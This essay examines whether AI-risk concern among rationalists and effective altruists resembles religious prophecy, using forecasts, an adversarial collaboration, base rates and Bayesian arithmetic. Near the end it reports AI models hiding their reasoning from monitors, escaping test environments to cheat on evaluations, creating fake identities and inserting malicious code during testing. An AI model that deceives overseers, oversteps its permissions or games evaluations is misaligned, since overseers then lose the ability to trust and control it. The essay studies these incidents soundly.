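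But the surveys don't show concern about AI falling after good news, which would be the most telling change. AI has advanced so quickly since 2015 that members have had few reasons to worry less. Members' level of engagement also predicts their priorities better than anything else does. Highly engaged members care more about AI, perhaps because they have learned the arguments or picked up their friends' opinions, or because people who disagreed have drifted away.

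LessWrong readers have also changed their predictions about the singularity considerably. In five censuses between 2011 and 2016, a quarter of respondents put it in 2150 or later. By 2023, a quarter put it in 2060 or later, and the median was 2040. Apocalyptic groups usually start with a near date and postpone it when it passes, whereas the typical LessWrong reader started with a distant date and moved it closer during the years when AI went from winning at Go to writing essays. New readers may account for some of the shift.

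Some people have revised their estimates in public. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he added a note raising it above 10%. In the forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, an effective altruist explains that an earlier method was "completely wrong" and had understated the risk more than tenfold. Two decimal places are too precise for a guess of this kind, but readers can at least see which step changed.

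Both became more worried, and a critic could suspect that this community finds it easier to raise its estimates of the danger than to lower them. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more painful admission in late 2020, when it announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It gave up hope of solving the problem but still believed in the danger, and it has since turned to campaigning for a halt to AI development.

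### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, researchers brought together eleven people who feared AI and eleven who didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the experiment, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the details. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended them.

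For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. The researchers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's view.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
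| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the start | 4% to 65% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

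The two groups were about equally stubborn when their changes are measured in odds, as Bayes' rule requires. The worried group's median odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, a factor of 1.33, and the sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2. In percentage points, only the worried group seems to have moved. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times at the end.

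Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out, and one of these went from 60% to 30%. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think that AI might take over without wiping people out, which the study didn't count as an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. These people responded to events, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little effect on their estimates.

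The sceptics had put in more than twice as many hours as the worried participants, and in follow-up surveys both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that people have wiped out large mammals on most continents. Many sceptics were still uncomfortable with their own estimates, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

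Participants also looked for **cruxes**, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. To show how informative the better cruxes were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person whose estimate is 25% and who gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. At least half the people in each group had a crux roughly that informative.

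One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group said in advance that it would worry less if nobody finds this by 2030, which answers Marc Andreessen's question about what would count against their fear. But on average the result would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents.

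Participants in such projects normally change their views only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest called it complicated. Field also gave his experts a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and neither changed their opinions much.

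This disagreement is especially awkward for rationalists, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal Bayesians can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same credences and know each other's current ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting credences is doubtful in practice. That assumption was plainly false here. So the failure to agree doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, but it suggests that much of each estimate came from assumptions that eight weeks of argument didn't change.

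Optimists and pessimists about extinction from AI at least disagree about things that evidence could settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. For example, LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

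The experiment has a weakness as a test of dogma because the organisers chose people who could explain their views and work with opponents. A dogmatist would probably have turned down the invitation.

### Predictions that have come due

Forecasts from the past are harder to explain away than attitudes. The table includes misses and hits by rationalists, with other forecasters for comparison.

| Made | Forecast | Result |
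|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: advanced nanotechnology by 2010, probably causing extinction | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky: his own team's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team never built one |
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo: AI that reasons step by step, limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million | All three happened |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | Nothing on that scale |
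| 2022 | Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: Yudkowsky at least 16%, Paul Christiano about 8% | AI systems reached it in July 2025 |
| 2022 | The same milestone: superforecasters expected it in 2035, AI experts in 2030 | July 2025 |
| 2023 | LessWrong census: GPT-5 by the end of 2024, median 60% | August 2025 |

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in Oxford, collected the first two failures and several others in a 2022 post on the EA Forum, "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He thought people who trusted Yudkowsky's very high P(doom) should know that he had confidently predicted an earlier apocalypse and been wrong. Commenters objected that Garfinkel had selected the failures, and that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first prediction. Yudkowsky has long told readers to disregard what he wrote in those years.

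Yudkowsky's youth is a fair excuse for getting the date wrong, but a weaker one for still expecting extinction, now from AI, after he stopped fearing nanotechnology. Yet in coming to fear AI, he also gave up his early enthusiasm for building a superhuman one, which came from believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that this was a terrible mistake that could have killed everybody and, unlike most prophets, published a long account of it in the Sequences.

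Garfinkel also pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small project with the right insight to race ahead without much computing power. Instead, large companies have improved AI over many years with enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagree about whose view the last decade's evidence supports.

He did better on the Olympiad result, giving it twice the probability that Christiano, an alignment researcher known for more moderate views, did. The superforecasters were off by ten years. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on a set of benchmarks, and the experts also underestimated progress. People who doubt AI catastrophe because superforecasters do should take this into account. But predicting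 that AI will be good at mathematics is very different from predicting that it will kill people, and superforecasters and experts in the tournament often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who writes on LessWrong, argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once expected it to be very hard to give a machine a good understanding of human values, and that GPT-4 clearly had one. They replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Their old essays do contain that distinction. But many readers had thought that getting a machine to understand human values was a large part of the problem, and few of them seem to have become less afraid when it turned out to be easier than they expected.

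### When the date moves

Other forecasters have moved their dates, some earlier and some later. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI would probably transform the world by about 2050. Two years later she changed the date to about 2040.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone a few years later. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028. By the end of 2025 his median had moved to around 2030, and in a new model from the group, the full automation of programming came several years later than in the old one.

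The forecasters had published a range of dates from the beginning and explained why they were changing it. This made them different from a prophet postponing the end of the world, which is how critics saw them. They also helped check other people's forecasts from a public survey against what happened, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes.

Wide ranges are also hard to test. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. That is probably an honest statement of how little anyone knows, but almost nothing that happens in the next decade could prove it wrong. The scenario's month-by-month details are much easier to test, but its authors are least committed to them.

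### The case that the community is closed

Outsiders who want to argue with rationalists first have to learn their terms. In Field's survey, 63% of AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. For "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, the figure was 77%. Experts who knew such terms tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But the link is weak, and it could exist because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, just as believers usually know more theology than atheists do.

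Members also defer to one another. Carlsmith admitted in his report that the people he talks to most about AI are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he can't easily correct. Ballan reports that effective altruists who defer more to mainstream experts give AI a lower priority. So those who put AI first may be thinking for themselves or trusting a different set of experts. Some may defer to a consensus that doesn't exist, since AE Studio found that members overestimate how longtermist their peers are.

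On the EA Forum, one member worried that as AI safety grew, people would join for "religious" reasons, such as money, conformity and the authority of leaders. Another replied that most people believe handwashing stops Covid because others they respect say so, and nobody calls that a religion. Deferring to others isn't religious in itself, but the evidence for handwashing came from people with no stake in a handwashing movement. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment shared the weakness of deferring to their own side, since one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

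The February 2026 summit shows how a consensus can reinforce itself. One researcher complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures in the field, polled them, and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. Another researcher said a better test was whether the organisers had invited each camp's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would score in the middle.

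Some critics describe pressure on dissenters as well as selection. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on extinction risk, published "Democratising Risk", which attacked how the field's leading thinkers study it. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop them, and that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish and whether funders would punish them. A young researcher who expects funders to punish criticism may keep quiet, even if none would.

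### Prizes for disagreeing

Few movements pay people to attack them, but effective altruists do. In 2022 they held a contest for criticism with $100,000 in prizes. One of the top awards went to a critique of GiveWell's calculations and another to a review of Cotra's forecast. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI, and both first prizes went to arguments against alarm:

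- Three economists argued that people who expect to be either rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expected AI to transform the world. Rates were low, so either investors didn't expect it or they were badly wrong.
- Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour.

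A funder can reward an objection without changing what it does. In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists complained in "Doing EA Better" that the movement welcomes shallow criticism and resists deeper criticism. It's easier for a donor to admit a mistake in a spreadsheet than to hear that he has too much power.

Still, the critics are easy to find. David Thorstad worked on his case against astronomical estimates at an Oxford institute that effective altruist donors helped to fund. Christiano's long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, from June 2022, is among the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history. In the 2023 census, "echo chamber" was a common answer to a question about the worst thing about the forum. Yudkowsky did ban discussion of Roko's basilisk, but he was trying to suppress a frightening idea rather than a doubt about AI risk. Overall, people can say almost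 anything about the arguments without being thrown out, but those who question the money and the leadership seem to face worse consequences.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people expect believers to cling to their beliefs when a prediction fails, and they usually learned this from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived in a Chicago suburb, had announced that a flood would destroy much of America on December 21, 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group by pretending to believe. They reported that when neither flood nor saucer came, members who had waited together became surer than before and started looking for converts. Festinger explained this by **cognitive dissonance**, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. He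 argued that people who had given up jobs and possessions for a prophecy couldn't bear to think it false, and that each new convert made it seem more likely.

The book sets out five conditions for this to happen:

1. People hold the belief with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise this.
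5. Each believer has the support of other believers.

Thomas Kelly's 2025 article "Debunking *When Prophecy Fails*" draws on newly opened archives of the research. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before December 21. After that date its members soon gave up their beliefs, the group broke up, and Martin recanted. The observers had also interfered badly, inventing psychic messages. Riecken let the members treat him as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped to bring about the events of the crucial night. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it.

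There was already reason for doubt in 1962, when the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group whose members had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They kept their faith when they came out but didn't seek converts. Other evidence supports cognitive dissonance, and some groups have survived failed predictions. But Martin's followers are no longer a reason to expect rationalists to do the same.

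Most rationalists wouldn't meet Festinger's third condition anyway. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe, so being alive in 2100 wouldn't prove her wrong. Yudkowsky has taken a much greater risk of being proved wrong. If a company builds superintelligence with present methods and people are still in charge a few years later, he can't save his prediction by changing the date. We will know the answers to the cruxes from the 2023 experiment sooner, in 2030.

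## If the resemblance is real, does it count against their warnings about AI?

Until events settle the question, many people will decide how seriously to take the warnings by looking at who gives them, which can be a mistake. The **genetic fallacy** is judging a belief true or false merely by its origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and when other countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry brought up the Nazis. But smoking causes cancer regardless of who noticed it first. Similarly, AI could kill everyone even if every rationalist feared it for purely religious reasons.

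### When origins do matter

Boudry thinks we can ignore where a belief came from only if we have solid independent evidence for it. Someone who can prove that there is no largest prime number needn't worry that he was drunk when he first heard it. But if a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you would be right to stop believing him, although the CIA could still be listening.

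Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that a belief isn't false, or even probably false, just because people formed it by wishful thinking or by asking a magic eight-ball. It would be probably false only if their method were wrong more often than chance, and few methods are that bad. But a critic can legitimately cite a belief's origin against the argument that it must be true because so many intelligent people hold it. That argument works only if the belief's truth best explains why they hold it, and the critic may have a better explanation, such as pressure to conform.

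A critic can fairly discount the argument that we should be terrified of AI because clever people in Berkeley are, but not testable claims about AI systems, which engineers can check for themselves.

Learning that rationalists are unreliable should still return you to the probability you would have assigned without their testimony. For a claim as extraordinary as human extinction, that may be very low. Someone who feared AI only because rationalists do should therefore lose most of that fear.

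Yudkowsky discussed much of this in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Yudkowsky advises readers to give priority to technical arguments when there are any. He also tells them to be extremely suspicious if they have rejected a source but still believe the ideas it first gave them.

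His own history is an awkward case for that last rule. He tells people to disregard what he wrote when he was about 20, but he already believed then, as he does now, that a superhuman machine would soon decide humanity's future. He could reply that AI has since advanced enormously, which is the kind of independent support he asks for. But that progress is better evidence that such machines are possible than that they would kill us.

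### The record of failed apocalypses

Some effective altruists have themselves argued against fearing AI by using base rates, which measure how often something happens among cases of a given kind. Suppose a stranger says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. He says that if we prepare, we will have heaven on earth and our descendants will fill the galaxy, but if we don't, we will all die. Few of us would examine his reasons, because people have made such announcements for thousands of years and all of them have been wrong. Someone raising money for AI safety sounds much like this stranger, with a superintelligence in place of God.

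Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a secular version of the argument. In living memory, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilization, but it has survived. The article treats religious prophecies separately, because believers usually expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, whereas modern people fear that technology will destroy it. It also grants that we should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

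Palladium's historical account is less helpful to sceptics than its opening suggests. It finds no popular fear that technology would end the world during the early Industrial Revolution, although people often say that every new technology has prompted such predictions. Some intellectuals later worried that the coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first such fear to spread widely came after the First World War, when writers and politicians throughout the West began to think that the next war would destroy civilization. That war did not destroy civilization, but it killed more than 60 million people, many of them in the kind of air raids that some had predicted.

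### Choosing the reference class

A **reference class** is the set of past cases that people compare a new case to when estimating its probability. Reference classes work well for familiar tasks. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. They would have made a better estimate by relying on their past essays, because the new essay resembled the old ones as closely as they resembled each other.

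Warnings about the end of the world differ from one another much more than student essays do. A sceptic can answer that they all come from the same kind of human mind, with the same taste for drama, and that this matters more than what they warn about. But other people can put AI in a different class and get a different answer.

| AI compared with | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | The Second Coming, the flood of 1954 | All wrong |
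| Fears that technology will end civilization | Industrial war, nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming | None has done so yet |
| Warnings of mass death | The Second World War, AIDS, Covid | Some right, though none of these killed everyone |
| Meetings with a far more capable rival | Aztecs and Spaniards, large mammals and humans | Often disastrous for the weaker side |

An Aztec official in 1519 who judged reports of strange ships by the record of past prophecies would have seen no reason to worry.

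Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice matters. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). If the AI warning belongs with, say, a thousand failed prophecies, the chance that it is right is about 0.1%. If it belongs with the five technological fears in the table, the chance is one in seven, or about 14%. The 14% is not a serious estimate, because the rule assumes that we start out knowing nothing, and five cases tell us very little. So few cases also can't show that a P(doom) of 10% is too high. Some of the five dangers aren't over, since nuclear weapons still exist.

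Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that people name a single false alarm, such as an old panic about coffee, and conclude that AI is safe. He points to tobacco and leaded petrol as dangers that people worried about too little. He argues that anyone who treats false alarms as a guide would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody seems to have counted. Counting would be hard, because people who collect false alarms tend to pick things they already know to be safe. Some alarms also look false only because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, and when little went wrong on January 1, 2000, many people decided the fear had been silly.

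Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. One physicist's mistake is weak evidence about superintelligence, just as one harmless drink is.

In 1942 some physicists warned that atomic bombs were coming, and in January 2020 some doctors warned that a new virus could kill millions. Both groups were right. A sceptic can fairly object that neither group predicted extinction.

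But no one could have a record of correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would survive to write it down. Suppose 1,000 planets each face five dangers, and each danger has a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 330 planets survive all five, and historians on every one of them can look back on five warnings that didn't come true. They can't conclude from this that the dangers were small. Philosophers disagree about whether having survived should still reassure them a little.

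This reply doesn't apply to failed prophecies of events that survivors could have seen, such as the return of Christ. It also doesn't explain why technology hasn't yet caused a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, which would leave many survivors to record it. And it gives no positive reason to think that AI is dangerous.

### A calculation with invented rates

Bayes' rule gives a more careful way to treat the resemblance as evidence. Suppose someone thinks the warning about AI has a 10% chance of being true, then learns that the people giving it behave rather like a religious movement. How far she should lower that probability depends on how much more often false warnings attract such movements than true ones do.

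Suppose 60% of true warnings and 80% of false ones attract a religion-like movement. Out of 1,000 warnings like this one, 100 are true, and 60 of those attract such a movement. Of the 900 false warnings, 720 do. So 60 of the 780 warnings with such a movement are true, and her credence falls from 10% to 7.7%. If only 20% of true warnings attract one, her credence falls to 20 out of 740, or 2.7%.

All the rates in this table are invented. The last column is for someone who starts at 25%.

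| True warnings that attract such a movement | False warnings that do | New credence, starting from 10% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 80% | 7.7% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 60% | 12.9% | 30.8% |

Critics and defenders disagree about these rates, and no one has measured them. A critic may think that a false warning needs loyal followers to survive, whereas a true one soon convinces ordinary experts, as the warning about the ozone layer did. A defender may think that any talk of everyone dying will attract people who want a purpose and a group to share it with, whether or not the danger is real. Someone could even argue for the last row on the grounds that a real danger keeps producing evidence that attracts new members.

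The 20% figure seems too low. Nuclear weapons, AIDS and climate change are real dangers, and all three inspired marches, vigils and devotion to leading figures. If these cases are typical, the resemblance should lower a person's credence somewhat, but not by three quarters. Even a credence of 2.7% means 216 million expected deaths among people now alive.

People can also easily count the resemblance twice. Someone who starts with a low credence in AI warnings because they sound like prophecies has already taken the resemblance into account, and shouldn't lower that credence again on learning that rationalists celebrate the Solstice.

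### Who is worried outside the community

The resemblance would matter less if people with no connection to rationalists or effective altruists had reached the same conclusion about AI. The idea is older than either movement, and older than I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best living example. He used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023, at 75, he changed his mind, partly because identical copies of a digital model can share what each of them learns, which brains can't do. He left Google that spring to speak freely, and has since put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. He didn't need the movement's money or approval, and he was warning about the consequences of his life's work.

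Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also became alarmed in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. He is a little less independent of rationalists and effective altruists than Hinton is, because he had read Stuart Russell's book on AI risk years earlier, and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, has accepted money from Open Philanthropy. But that money came two years after he changed his mind, so it can't have caused the change. Both men's reasons for expecting AI to seek control closely resemble ones that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already published, so we shouldn't count their arguments as entirely separate discoveries. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, thinks the danger is negligible.

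In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents have no known tie to effective altruism, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, came out of the rationalist community and has received effective altruist funding. This may have affected which questions the researchers were asked, but it doesn't change what they answered.

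Field had similar ties, since an AI safety fellowship paid for his survey. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, leaving out the safety researchers he surveyed makes little difference to how strongly respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.95 and people in industry averaged 3.71, on a scale where 4 means "agree".

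His figures also contain a small sign of independent thinking. About half the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence" beyond perhaps the name. So at least 14% accepted roughly the idea behind the term without having studied it. They might not have thought of it if they hadn't read it in the questionnaire.

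### Inside the laboratories

The people who build the most advanced models have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. In November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their companies' strongest unreleased models are safe to release, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The sources described models that hide their reasoning or produce misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that testers sometimes could not keep these systems under control.

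These employees are probably the least independent of the movement's ideas. Many of Anthropic's early staff had ties to effective altruism, and Evan Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he was one of three Anthropic researchers who went public the night Jacob Coxon resigned. The sources for the November report are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of them were already afraid when they took their jobs.

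Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees may be more worried because they know more, or because they joined early, when these companies attracted people who already feared AI. To tell which, we would need to know what they believed when they were hired.

Their financial interests mostly favour keeping quiet. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. Employees who own shares would lose money if training stopped. Telling customers that a company can't control its product would be a strange way to advertise it, though a cynic may say that frightening stories make the models look powerful.

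Some people are independent of the movement but have seen only public evidence, while others have seen more but may have started with the movement's beliefs. Hinton is close to the ideal witness on how neural networks learn, but his view on whether they will kill everyone is a judgment about something nobody has observed.

### How much to defer, and what to check

A person who can't follow the technical arguments has to decide whom to trust. The resemblance to a religion gives her a good reason to be careful about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1:9, and one well-informed person's warning doubles those odds. Warnings from three people who reached their views separately would raise the odds to 8:9, or 47%. If all three got their opinion from the same essays and added nothing of their own, their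 warnings should count as one and raise the odds only to 2:9, or 18%.

Agreement among the people who know the arguments best can also be misleading. If a case for AI catastrophe has six steps, each accepted by 80% of the people who hear it, and people stop listening once they reject a step, then about 260 out of 1,000 people will hear the whole case and believe it. They will notice that nearly everyone who has studied the subject agrees with them, and that whichever step a sceptic rejects, most people who heard it found it convincing. This would happen even if the conclusion were false, and it may partly explain why experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry more.

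She has just as much reason to be wary of the other side. Investors who talk mainly to other investors also share opinions and drop people who disagree, and they have more money at stake.

So it makes sense to want evidence from people in neither camp. Drug regulators ask for controlled trials even when they think the inventor is honest, because an honest person can still see what he hopes to see. Governments could require companies to let outside testers examine their strongest models before release, and could fund tests by both researchers who doubt the danger and those who fear it.

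Some outside checks already exist. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions while testing Anthropic and OpenAI models on cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment to cheat on an evaluation.

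These results support one step in the argument, that capable systems sometimes pursue a goal in ways their makers never wanted. That support doesn't depend on whether rationalists resemble religious believers. The results don't show that a future system would aim to get rid of people, or that it would succeed.

No safe experiment could show whether an AI system far more capable than people would defeat humanity. Outsiders can examine the arguments, but they will also have to rely on other people's judgment, so whether those people think like members of a religion matters more on this question.
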